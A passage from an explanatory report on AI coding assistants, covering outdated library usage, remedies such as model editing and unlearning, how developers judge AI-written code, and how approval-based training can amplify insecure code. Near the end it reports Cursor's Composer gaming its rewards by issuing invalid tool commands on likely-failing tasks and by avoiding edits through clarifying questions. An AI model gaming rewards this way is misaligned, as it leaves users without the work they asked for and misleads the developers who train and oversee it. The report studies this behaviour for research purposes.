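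With only a short description of the change, the models tried to use the updated function in 75% of their outputs, and 43% of those outputs ran. With the full documentation, they tried to use it in 93% of outputs, and 66% of those ran. The share of all outputs that used the update and ran therefore rose from about 32% to 62%. It reached about 70% when the researchers also told the models to reason first and then check their own code. Code that runs can still give a wrong result, so the share of correct outputs may be lower.

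Deprecated functions were the easiest case. With the documentation in the prompt, the models used the recommended replacement 95% of the time, and 99% after checking their own code. They had more trouble when a function kept its name but its arguments changed. A common mistake was to call the right function but ignore the new arguments. Outdated knowledge seems to persist more in the arguments than in the choice of function.

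Almost half of the outputs that used the update but still failed to run had faults unrelated to outdated knowledge, such as syntax errors. Stronger models would probably make fewer of these.

### Library versions with known flaws

The most recent evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who gave 1,000 Stack Overflow questions to ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released in February or March 2026. They asked each model to write code and put a version number beside every library it used. Between 37% and 56% of the answers, depending on the model, included at least one library version with a known flaw.

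The models tended to choose the same versions. When they named a version of `requests`, a library for fetching web pages, it was 2.31.0 in 75% of cases. The typical version was released 9 to 31 months before the model's training data ended, and most of the flaws were public by then. The researchers suggest that older versions appear in more documentation and project files, which would fit the explanation for deprecated functions. But they did not examine the training data, and for six of the ten models they got the end date by asking the model.

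The exposure figures probably overstate the danger. The researchers included only libraries with at least one recorded flaw, and a program may never use the flawed part of a library. They also treated a library without a version number as if the model had specified the latest release as of February 2026. The most common vulnerable entry, with 400 occurrences, was Django 6.0.1. Django 6.0 came out in December 2025, after the training data of nine of the ten models had ended, so most of those occurrences must come from the researchers' rule rather than from versions the models specified. The rule matters less for GPT-5.4, which gave a version for 95% of the libraries, and 46% of its answers still included a vulnerable one.

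In another test, the researchers asked for a separate list of required libraries, as many Python projects have. The models then often left out the version numbers. GPT-5.4 specified one for only 6% of libraries. Leaving them out avoids tying the project to an old release, but someone who installs the same program later may get different versions of its libraries.

Old versions also caused programs to fail. Many of the chosen versions conflicted with each other, and some needed `distutils`, a module that Python 3.12 no longer includes. Claude Sonnet 4.6's code passed 7% of a set of programming tasks under Python 3.12 when the model chose the versions, mostly because the libraries would not install. It passed 46% when the researchers supplied them. GPT-5.4 passed slightly under half either way, so the problem did not affect all the new models equally.

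### Comparing the remedies

The table compares results with and without each remedy. The tasks differ, so the sizes of the improvements are not directly comparable between studies.

| Remedy | Models | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documentation (Misra and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 | Version-specific problems solved | 49% | 59% |
| Full documentation instead of a short description (Ashik and colleagues) | 11 older models | Outputs that used the update and ran | 32% | 62% |
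| An instruction to avoid versions with known flaws (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 | Answers with a vulnerable version | 46% | 44% |
| A list of safer versions (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 | Answers with a vulnerable version | 46% | 11% |
| Replacing deprecated calls after generation (Lin and colleagues) | Three small models | Completions with the current function, in new code | 1–3% | 97–98% |
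| Editing the model (Lin and colleagues) | Three small models | Completions with the current function, in new code | 1–3% | 74–84% |

Telling the models to avoid flawed versions had almost no effect, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse with this instruction. The list worked much better because the researchers had already looked up the flaws in a database. The models still used some flawed versions because a few libraries had no version without a known flaw, and because the models added libraries not on the list.

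*LLMs Meet Library Evolution* introduced the replacement method. A program checks the model's output against a list of deprecated functions. When it finds one, it deletes the call and everything after it, inserts the new function's name, and has the model continue from there. This works with any model, but it needs an up-to-date list, and generating the code twice roughly doubles the time.

Replacing a deprecated function may take more than changing its name. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, has deprecated `torch.svd` in favour of `torch.linalg.svd`. The old function splits a matrix *A* into *U*, *S* and *V*. For real numbers, *A* equals *U* × diag(*S*) × *V*ᵀ, where diag(*S*) has the values of *S* on its diagonal and *V*ᵀ is the transpose of *V* (*V* with its rows and columns swapped). The new function returns *V*ᵀ instead of *V*. If the program still transposes the third result, it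 computes *U* × diag(*S*) × *V*. When *A* is square, the sizes still fit, so the program runs but usually gives the wrong matrix, whereas the deprecated call would have given the right one.

Model editing is meant to avoid this by changing the model's parameters so that it produces the new call itself. Lin and colleagues report that, on the examples used for editing, their edited models reproduced the correct call, including its arguments, in 64% to 92% of cases, compared with 13% to 23% for the replacement method. The advantage disappeared in new code, where the figures were 10% to 21% for editing and 14% to 23% for replacement.

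Editing can also damage the rest of the model. Lin and colleagues found almost no change on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. But when Liu, He and colleagues (2026) applied the same editing method in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, one model's score fell from 52% to 4%, and another's from 57% to zero. They attribute the damage to editing on a large scale, as repeated changes towards fixed replacements affected unrelated code. That may explain the difference, but it also suggests that the method is unsafe for the many functions a real assistant would need to update.

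Liu and colleagues had better results with unlearning, which makes a model less likely to produce a deprecated function but doesn't require a particular replacement. The best of their eight methods trains the model away from completions with the deprecated function and reinforces other completions it already produces. They tested it on code for which each model had produced a deprecated function in at least one of five attempts. The share of completions with the deprecated function fell from 28–34% to 2–5%, and HumanEval scores changed by less than one percentage point.

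After unlearning, the models no longer wrote the deprecated function, but they did not always write its replacement. The share of completions with the recommended replacement rose from 20% to 35% in one model, but only from 14% to 15% in another. The remaining completions used other functions, which may or may not have been suitable. Unlearning also worked less well for functions deprecated after the model's training data ended, which are the ones for which an existing model most needs an update.

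## How well people judge code written by AI

Developers must decide whether to keep code from an AI model, and companies that train models often ask people to choose between two outputs. These judgements could be better than forum votes, because the person examines the code itself instead of adding to a score that others have started. In experiments, developers have recognised incorrect code fairly well but have usually failed to notice when one program was less secure than another.

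### Choosing between two programs

Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, tested developers with CodePrefBench, a collection of 1,364 pairs of programs. For 1,219 of the pairs, the researchers could determine the better program without asking anyone's opinion. Of these, 660 matched a correct program written by a person against an AI model's program that had failed a test. For another 352, the researchers counted processor instructions to see which program was faster. The remaining 207 were about security. For these, the researchers took Python code in which a static analysis tool had found a flaw, asked GPT-4o to fix it, and ran the tool again to confirm the fix.

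Eighteen developers judged the pairs. Three developers judged each pair, and the majority decided. Almost all of them had programmed for more than two years, and 43% rated their Python as advanced. Each developer took 7.8 minutes per pair on average, so the three together spent 23.4 minutes on each pair. Even at California's minimum wage, that would cost about six dollars.

A correct choice earned one point and a tie earned half a point, so developers who called every pair a tie would have scored 50%. The table splits the published scores into correct choices, ties and wrong choices.

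| Property | Score | Chose the better program | Tie | Chose the worse program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% |
| Efficiency | 74.9% | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% |
| Security | 59.7% | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% |

Despite the security score of 59.7%, developers rated the vulnerable program as more secure in only about 3% of pairs. They rated the two programs as equally secure in almost three quarters of pairs, and when they did see a difference, they were right about 87% of the time. Similarly, Stack Overflow voters neither favoured Java answers with insecure code nor marked them down.

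The developers' notes suggest that the ties arose because judging a program's security took specialist knowledge, whereas they could test by hand whether it worked. Haste does not explain the ties, because developers spent longer on efficiency and security pairs (about 9 minutes) than on correctness pairs (6.8 minutes). They were also unaware of a problem, as none reported low confidence for any of the three properties.

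Several AI models from 2024 did much better than the developers on the same security pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 98% and Mistral Large 2 scored 99.5%, so a judge with the right knowledge could find the flaws in the code. On correctness, the best of these models scored 69%, well below the developers. When the researchers stopped telling two of their own small models to judge security, the models' scores on the security pairs fell from 95% to 83% and from 92% to 74%.

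The security result probably slightly understates how well the developers judged security. Static analysis tools sometimes flag code that is harmless in context, such as MD5 used to check a download. A developer who called such a pair equally secure would be right but still lose half a point. But this is unlikely to account for most of the 153 ties.

The remaining 145 pairs in CodePrefBench had no correct answer. The researchers had one AI model write eight solutions to each of 309 programming tasks, paired the two that differed most, and asked three developers which one they would use. They kept only the pairs on which the developers' preferences did not conflict, fewer than half of the total. Competent developers can easily disagree about which of two programs is better overall.

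### Wrong answers that read well

An early study of AI answers to programming questions found that people often missed correctness errors too. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) gave 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They checked its answers against the accepted ones and documentation, and found errors in 52% of them. The faulty code rarely had syntax errors, which a programmer would notice at once. Most of it used the wrong logic, or called library functions that did not exist or did something else.

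The researchers then showed 12 programmers, mostly students, pairs of answers to eight of the questions. One answer came from ChatGPT and the other was the accepted answer from Stack Overflow, both in the same format. The participants had 20 minutes and could search the web and run the code. They preferred the human answer 65% of the time. When an answer was wrong, they failed to notice 39% of the time.

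Of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred, 77% were wrong. However, the researchers had chosen five questions that ChatGPT got wrong and three that it got right, so about 63% of the preferred answers would have been wrong if participants had chosen at random. With only 56 comparisons in the study, the difference could easily be chance. The figure does show that participants were not picking out ChatGPT's correct answers.

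Seven of the 12 participants said that ChatGPT's clear, thorough explanations had made them believe wrong answers. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missing an error. The explanations may have had the same effect that van der Linden and colleagues found on Stack Overflow, where readers trusted well-explained answers whether or not the code was secure.

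The error rate is now out of date. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve 85% of a large set of programming contest problems. Models have continued to improve, and many assistants can now run and correct their code before showing it to anyone. The finding about readers may still hold, since newer models also write clear and thorough explanations. Mistakes could even be harder to catch now that they are rarer, because a reader who has seen an assistant succeed many times has less reason to check.

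### When people can run the code

People should find it easier to compare two programs when they can run both. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where anyone could request a program and receive versions from two anonymous AI models. The site ran both programs and waited until both had finished before showing the results side by side, so that users wouldn't simply favour the faster model. Users could try out the programs and edit the code, then vote for one, call a tie or reject both.

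The site collected more than 14,000 conversations in five months. The researchers kept 4,731 votes from conversations in which the user had made at least two requests and the code had run. In one example, a user asked for an online photo gallery. Both models' code looked reasonable to read, but only one version displayed a good gallery when it ran.

The study supports running code before judging it, but it had no group of voters who judged the same programs without running them. Instead, AI models predicted the votes with and without seeing the results of running the code. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 55% to 64% when it saw the results, and most of the other models also improved. But a judge that sees what the voters saw should be better at predicting their votes, even if the votes are wrong. The experiment therefore supports giving AI judges the results, but it doesn't show how much running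 the code improved the voters' own accuracy.

Many of the requests were for web pages, games and diagrams, where much of the quality is visible on the screen but security usually isn't. A login page looks the same whether or not it stores passwords safely, and a voter who clicks through it normally has no reason to attack it. The researchers also invited voters to rate aspects such as correctness, efficiency, maintainability and visual design, but they did not list security.

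Even when voters could see the code running, they often divided almost evenly between two models. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, analysed the BigCodeArena votes, leaving out ties and rejections. In 27 of 66 pairs of models (41%), the split was between 50–50 and 60–40. Voters may still have had strong preferences, with about half favouring each model, perhaps because each was better at different tasks.

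The exact figure of 41% is doubtful. The ten models on the site can form only 45 pairs, so Lee must have included other models or counted some pairs twice. Lee also included pairs with as few as ten votes. With that few, two equally good models have about a one-in-three chance of a split more lopsided than 60–40. The figure is hard to compare with the one for Chatbot Arena, a similar site for general conversation, where Lee found close splits in 18% of pairs but counted only pairs with at least 200 votes.

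Close splits matter because it takes many votes to tell them apart from a tie. If a share ½ + δ of voters prefer one model, the number of votes needed is roughly

*n* ≈ 2.63 / δ²

for a 90% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of reporting a difference where none exists. A 60–40 split needs about 263 votes and a 55–45 split needs about 1,050. If the 4,731 votes were spread evenly over 45 pairs, each pair would have about 105, including ties. Many small differences in the ranking are therefore too uncertain to rely on.

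### Readability and fit

Much of this research treats people's preferences as attempts to pick the correct program, which is sometimes unfair. Developers who have to maintain a program have good reason to prefer clear names, short functions and code that follows the project's conventions. Test suites don't normally check for these qualities, so asking developers may be the best way to measure them.

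Zhong and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, found some support for this view. They wrote 30 instructions about how code should look or be organised, such as keeping lines under a certain length, limiting the number of branches in a function, or using a particular documentation style. A program can check whether code follows each one. They added the instructions to two standard sets of programming tasks and measured how well 31 models followed them. They compared the results with the models' coding ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which come from more than 800,000 votes.

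The researchers combined the two measures into a single score,

α × (instructions followed) + (1 − α) × (tasks solved),

and tried values of α from 0 to 1. The combined score matched the ratings best at intermediate values. For everyday programming tasks, the best weight on instructions was 0.4 or 0.7, depending on whether the researchers compared the ratings themselves or only the order of the models. Taken alone, following instructions predicted the order of the models better than solving the tasks did. For contest problems, solving the tasks was the better predictor, which makes sense because few people care about the style of a contest solution.

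Part of this result follows from the method: the values 0 and 1 mean using one measure alone, so the best combination can never do worse than either. Still, the improvement was clear and appeared on both sets of tasks. A more important limitation is that the study compared whole models, not individual votes, and models that follow style instructions well may also be better in other ways that voters notice. It is reasonable to conclude that people value both working code and adherence to style instructions, but not that any particular vote reflects a careful judgement of either.

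Adding five instructions to a task reduced the models' success at solving it by about 6% on average, although none of the instructions changed what the code had to do. Voters who favour tidy code could therefore sometimes choose a program that works less well.

Readable code can also mislead a judge. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues trained small AI models to choose between programs. When comments were left in the code, accuracy at picking the correct program fell from 63% to 59% for one model and from 60% to 53% for another. The researchers suggest that comments can make faulty code look good. They tested only models, but the participants who trusted ChatGPT's explanations explained their own mistakes in a similar way.

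Zhong and colleagues did not test security, and none of this evidence supports using preference to measure it. The safe version of a program may even look worse. For example, a developer who values short code could reasonably prefer the empty trust manager to the key store.

### Confidence in the finished program

Most developers ask an assistant for code, change it, and decide when it is good enough, rather than choosing between two finished programs. Two studies from 2023 examined this process with Codex, an early coding model from OpenAI, and reached different conclusions. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) summarises both.

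In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry and colleagues gave 47 students and professionals five security tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Participants who used Codex wrote significantly less secure code than those who didn't, and were more likely to overestimate its security. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval and colleagues asked 58 students to program a linked list (a basic way to store a sequence of items) in C. Codex helped them write correct code and increased the number of critical security bugs by at most 10%.

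The tasks may explain much of the difference. Writing a linked list is a standard exercise, and a more correct program may also have fewer memory errors. In a task about security, help making the code work protects the user less. A 2024 study by Asare and colleagues complicates this explanation. Its 25 participants wrote more secure C code with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, but only on the harder problem.

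Mousavi and colleagues tested 44 professional Java developers, each of whom completed one task with Copilot and another without it. Copilot used GPT-4o, which was no longer a leading model when the study appeared in July 2026. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other used Google's version of OAuth, a system that lets a program read a user's data with the user's permission but without their password. The researchers told everyone that their work would be assessed for security as well as correctness. Participants could use the web in both tasks.

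| | Encrypted connection, no AI | Encrypted connection, Copilot | OAuth, no AI | OAuth, Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Wrote working code | 22 | 22 | 10 | 20 |
| Average time | 26 minutes | 14 minutes | 62 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Wrote fully secure code | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agreed that they had solved the task securely | 77% | 64% | 64% | 77% |
| Said that their solution was not secure | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

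Copilot doubled the number of working OAuth programs and saved a lot of time on both tasks, but it made no significant difference to security. Nobody in either group wrote fully secure code, so counting fully secure programs could not have revealed any harm from Copilot. The counts for each type of mistake were also similar with and without it.

The standard was strict, and the mistakes varied in seriousness. In the connection task, 37 of the 44 developers used an outdated version of the encryption protocol or did not specify a version. Omitting the version is dangerous only if the Java installation still allows old versions. But all 44 programs failed to check that the server's name matched its certificate, so an attacker with a valid certificate for a different site could impersonate the server. All the OAuth programs lacked several standard protections, including a random value that ties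 Google's reply to the user's original request.

Only three of the 44 developers wrote a trust manager that accepts every certificate. The researchers had installed the server's certificate on every machine in advance, so Java's safe default worked without an error and few developers had a reason to replace it. This fits the evidence from Stack Overflow, where people approved this kind of trust manager because it cleared an error. Java had no such default for the name check, and leaving the check out caused no visible problem.

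The developers were overconfident both with and without Copilot. With Copilot, fewer of them recognised that their code was insecure, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the OAuth developers without Copilot may also have disagreed that they had "solved this task securely" because their program did not work. The result therefore differs from Perry and colleagues' finding that an assistant made people overconfident.

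The developers also rarely asked Copilot about security. Seven of the 44 mentioned it, and five of those had copied the wording from the task description. One of the other two told Copilot to act as a security expert, but it still produced a trust manager that accepted every certificate, with a note to replace it before real use. When the developer asked it to check the code again, Copilot fixed the problem. The other developer asked for a security review of a working OAuth program, received useful advice about storing credentials, and finished the task without following it.

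The researchers later reopened 38 of the conversations with Copilot and asked it to improve the code "based on security best practices". In the connection program, Copilot corrected the protocol version in 13 of 14 cases and fixed the one trust manager that accepted everything, but it added the missing name check in only 42% of cases. In the OAuth program, it recommended safer storage of passwords and keys but did not mention most of the flaws, including the missing random value.

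## How approval enters the training of coding assistants

Developers can train coding assistants on human approval by selecting popular code for pretraining, turning forum votes into preference data, paying people to compare outputs, or recording which suggestions users accept. If the people who approve code overlook a security flaw, training tends to leave the flaw as common as it was, unless they prefer the insecure version for another reason, such as its being shorter. Training then makes the flaw more common, even if nobody likes insecure code.

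### Popularity as a filter

The simplest way to use approval in training is to drop unpopular code before pretraining. For example, a developer might keep only accepted Stack Overflow answers. In Chen and colleagues' Java sample, this would have left the share of insecure answers unchanged at 45%.

The closest thing to an upvote on GitHub is a star, which users give to a whole project. In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether starred projects make better training data. They trained small models on Python, Java and JavaScript, and for one model they kept only files from projects with at least five stars. This cut the collection from about 268 gigabytes to 83.

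The filter made the model worse in Java, JavaScript and Python. The share of programming problems for which at least one of 100 attempts passed the tests fell by 3% to 6% across the three languages. In all three, the model was also worse at exactly restoring single lines removed from working programs. In Java, it restored 54% of the lines with the filter, compared with 64% without it.

Having less training data could explain some of the drop. But the filtered model fell behind early in training, so Ben Allal and colleagues concluded that the quality of the data had fallen too. That is plausible, but the data may instead have become less varied, since popular projects may cover a narrower range of tasks. The tests checked only whether code worked, so the experiment doesn't show whether starred code is any safer.

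Even without a filter, widely copied code carries extra weight in pretraining. Developers reduce this effect by removing near-duplicate files, and stricter removal slightly improved the models in the same study. But this method compares whole files, so if programmers have pasted a ten-line trust manager into a thousand different programs, most of the copies will remain.

### Forum votes as preferences

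Votes can also show a model which of two answers people preferred. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, made 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange. They gave an answer with *u* upvotes the score

log₂(1 + *u*), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted it.

Answers with a negative vote count scored −1. For each question, the researchers picked two answers with different scores and labelled the higher-scoring one as better. Because only the order of the scores matters, the main effects of the logarithm are that an acceptance counts about as much as a doubling of the votes and that rounding excludes many pairs with similar vote counts.

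Suppose two people have answered the certificate question. The accepted answer uses the empty trust manager and has 63 upvotes, while a later answer that uses the key store has 7.

| Answer | Upvotes | log₂(1 + *u*) | Acceptance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty trust manager | 63 | 6 | +1 | 7 |
| Key store | 7 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Training on this pair makes the reward model score the insecure answer higher. If nothing else changed, the secure answer would need 181 upvotes to rank higher. A specialist's downvote on the first answer would have no effect, because log₂(63) still rounds to 6.

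Real data would also contain pairs in which the secure answer has more votes. Chen and colleagues found no general tendency for insecure Java answers to score higher or lower, so across many questions these pairs should largely offset those in which the insecure answer has more votes. Many flaws would therefore probably have little effect on the reward model's scores, and insecure code would score higher only where it comes with something voters like.

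Askell and colleagues used the votes only to prepare a model for training on smaller sets of comparisons for other tasks, such as judging summaries. The preparation worked better when the model learned to label one answer "good" and the other "bad" than when it learned to rank them. The researchers suspected that the model often had to unlearn the ranking it had learned from votes. Later training may therefore remove some of what a model learns from forum votes.

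The public project StackLLaMA used Stack Exchange votes to train a model that answers questions. Beeching, Belkada and colleagues (2023), in *StackLLaMA*, first trained Meta's LLaMA model further on Stack Exchange text. According to Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, they then trained a reward model on 100,000 pairs of answers, using the site's scores to decide which answer users had preferred. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model's description page, Hugging Face's *Llama-se-rm-peft*, states that the aim is to produce answers that Stack Exchange users would have rated more highly, and advises people to check the answers against other sources.

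The model sometimes filled its answers with code-block markers. Answers containing code usually ranked higher on the site, so the reward model had learned to give these markers high scores even when there was no code between them. Readers would notice this fault at once, but the answers would have looked fine if the reward model had instead learned to favour short fixes for certificate errors.

In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) examine the weaknesses of votes more directly. They note that an answer's position on the page affects its votes and that popular answers attract more votes because they are already popular. A reward model they trained on Stack Exchange votes gave low scores to ChatGPT answers that people rated highly.

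That model was also poor at distinguishing answers to a question from answers to related questions. Its training data contained no off-topic answers, because both answers in each pair addressed the same question. When the researchers added off-topic answers as bad examples, the model's ranking score rose from 31 to 64, on a scale where 100 means a suitable answer always comes first and 50 means it always comes second. A reward model learns differences that appear consistently in its training pairs, and votes on Java answers do not consistently separate secure code from insecure code.

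There is little direct evidence of how vote-based training affects code. Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Question Answering in Programming domain*, applied similar scoring, including the logarithm and acceptance bonus, to Python questions on Stack Overflow. But they excluded all posts containing code blocks, and their attempt to train a model on the resulting pairwise rewards failed.

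### Paid comparisons

Developers also pay people to compare outputs. Augment Code, which makes a coding assistant, writes in *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* that this usually requires tens of thousands of comparisons or more. Raters can struggle to tell good models apart. In Askell and colleagues' study, contractors preferred a model with 12 billion parameters to one with 52 billion in 45% of comparisons. The two models may have been similar, but the researchers suggested that raters might need detailed instructions to distinguish models of this size.

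Many developers turn such choices into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, list OpenAI's InstructGPT and Meta's Llama 3 among the projects that have used it. If two outputs have rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, the model gives the probability that a rater prefers the first as

*P* = exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)).

The probability that a rater prefers the first output depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If 70% of raters prefer the first output, its reward is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

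The next step is to train the assistant to earn high rewards. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because the reward model is reliable only for outputs like those it learned from. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the best possible result of this training. For a request *x* and an output *y*, the new probability is

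π(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β) / *Z*(*x*).

Here π₀ is the starting model's probability, β is the weight of the penalty, and *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1. Training therefore rescales the probabilities the model already had according to the rewards, and the smaller β is, the further the rewards can move the new model from the old one. Direct preference optimisation, which the paper introduces, aims for the same result but trains the assistant on the pairs without a separate reward model, so the raters still influence the assistant.

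Suppose that a model answers a certain request with insecure code 45% of the time, and that all its insecure versions have one reward and all its secure versions another. If a share *q* of raters prefer the insecure version, *Z* cancels out and the formula becomes

odds of insecure code after training = odds before × (*q* / (1 − *q*))^(1/β).

The odds of insecure code before training are 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. If raters are indifferent to the flaw, *q* is 0.5, the odds are multiplied by 1, and the model still writes insecure code 45% of the time. This can be called inheritance, since the model keeps the flaws it learned in pretraining. If 70% of raters prefer the insecure version and β is 0.5, the odds are multiplied by (0.7/0.3)², or 5.44, and rise to about 4.45. In this case, which can be called amplification, the model writes insecure code about 82% of the time.

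The table shows how the result depends on the raters and the penalty.

| Raters who prefer the insecure version | Insecure code, β = 1 | Insecure code, β = 0.5 | Insecure code, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 27% | 1% |
| 50% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 52% | 47% | 49% | 65% |
| 70% | 66% | 82% | Over 99% |

With a weak penalty, even a slight preference has a large effect. At β = 0.1, a 52% preference, which would be hard to detect in a small study, raises the insecure share from 45% to 65%. Real training usually stops short of this theoretical optimum, and real reward models make errors, so the figures are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

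Amplification can occur even if the raters do not want insecure code. If the insecure version is shorter, as the empty trust manager is, a 70% preference for it could come entirely from raters who like short programs.

The same formula can also predict a decrease in insecure code. The developers who judged the security pairs in CodePrefBench rarely chose the vulnerable program. If their ties are split evenly, they preferred it about 40% of the time. At β = 0.5, that rate would lower the insecure share from 45% to 27%. But those developers were judging security specifically, and they were comparing two versions of the same code. Raters who choose the better answer overall may give security less weight, or none.

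Rafailov and colleagues use programming to explain why developers want preference training. An assistant should recognise common programming mistakes but imitate the rarer examples of good code when it writes its own. Preference training can achieve this only to the extent that the preferences identify the good code.

### Learning from users as they work

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains its Tab model on users' choices. The model suggests the next change as a programmer types, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, so the company collects far more judgements than it could buy from paid raters.

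Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simple reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

Showing a suggestion therefore raises the model's expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward is more complicated and also accounts for the suggestion's size, but works on the same principle.

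This reward affects what the model writes as well as when it makes a suggestion. If users accept the empty trust manager 60% of the time and the longer key-store version 40% of the time, the expected rewards are 0.35 and 0.15, so training favours the empty trust manager. A separate filter that hid unpopular suggestions would not change the code the model writes. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain believe that GitHub Copilot used such a filter in 2022, but they wanted to change the model itself.

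The training works only if the feedback comes from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release new versions frequently. Releasing one and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model had a 28% higher acceptance rate than its predecessor and made 21% fewer suggestions. These figures imply that users accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The main gain was fewer unwanted suggestions, which helps programmers but has no obvious connection with security.

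In 2026 Cursor described a similar method for Composer, its model for larger tasks, which can edit several files and run commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that the company turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and checks it on test tasks. Cursor can release a new version every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the method modestly improved Composer 1.5.

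| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits stay in the project | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those commands as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

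Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live training than in simulated training, because real users complain when their work doesn't get done, whereas a model that cheats on a benchmark gets a higher score. This argument is good for faults that users notice, like the two that Cursor fixed, but much weaker for security flaws, which give users nothing to complain about and do not change the number of edits.

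The feedback also arrives too early to reflect some security flaws. Programmers usually accept a Tab suggestion before running the code, and Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but an attacker might not find a flaw for months. At one version every five hours, Cursor could release about 1,750 versions of Composer in a year.

Whether an edit stays in the project is a more informative signal, since a developer may remove it after a reviewer or scanning tool flags a flaw. But this helps only if someone finds the flaw while Cursor is still tracking the edit. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before a user returns to judge the finished result. The user would then have more to look at, but would still mostly see the program's ordinary behaviour.

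Live feedback is only part of Composer's training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes large-scale reinforcement learning on simulated coding tasks, which rewards code for being correct, concise and consistent with good engineering practice. Additional rewards cover coding style and communication. This training depends less on users' approval, especially where tests decide whether the code is correct, but a reward for concise code could still favour an insecure shortcut.

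### What other companies disclose

GitHub describes a similar move away from simple acceptance in *The road to better completions*. It had optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, which could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many of the accepted characters stay in the code. The training rewards for its newer completion model cover quality, relevance and helpfulness. They include a preference for modern APIs, which directly addresses outdated code, but GitHub does not list security among them.

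Approval can also influence an assistant after training, when a company decides which version to release. GitHub first trained the model for Copilot's next-edit suggestions on code changes that developers had submitted for review. The model was too cautious with unfinished code, so GitHub replaced this data with recordings of volunteers editing code. It later added reinforcement learning, with a large AI model as the judge. The release decision depended on tests with real users, in which GitHub measured how often they accepted or hid suggestions and how quickly the suggestions appeared. GitHub tested nearly 30 candidates over one summer and released none of them. The version it released in November raised the acceptance rate by 26.5%. Choosing the most accepted model from many candidates can favour insecure shortcuts even if acceptance plays no part in training.

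GitHub has since expanded its use of feedback. Its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April 2026 the company would use data from individual Copilot accounts for training unless users opted out. The data include suggestions that users accepted or modified, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. GitHub excludes business accounts, which probably removes many of the projects with formal security reviews. The company expects the data to make suggestions more secure, but the result it reports from an earlier trial with Microsoft employees is a higher acceptance rate.

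According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, most other companies train on fixed datasets or paid comparisons and release new models every few months. That gives them more time to check for flaws between versions, but the comparisons still depend on what the raters notice. An outsider trying to estimate how much any of these methods amplifies insecure code would need to know how often people choose the insecure version when a secure one is available, and how strongly those choices affect training. Cursor and GitHub publish acceptance rates for their suggestions, but not separate rates for secure and insecure code.

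## Whether assistants inherit insecure code from approval

Without such figures, researchers have to judge the effect of approval from the code that finished assistants write. That code usually works but often has security flaws. The most useful measure is the joint pass rate, the share of programs that pass both functional and security tests. A functional test checks that the code gives the expected result, and a security test attacks the code and checks that the attack fails.

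### How large the gap is

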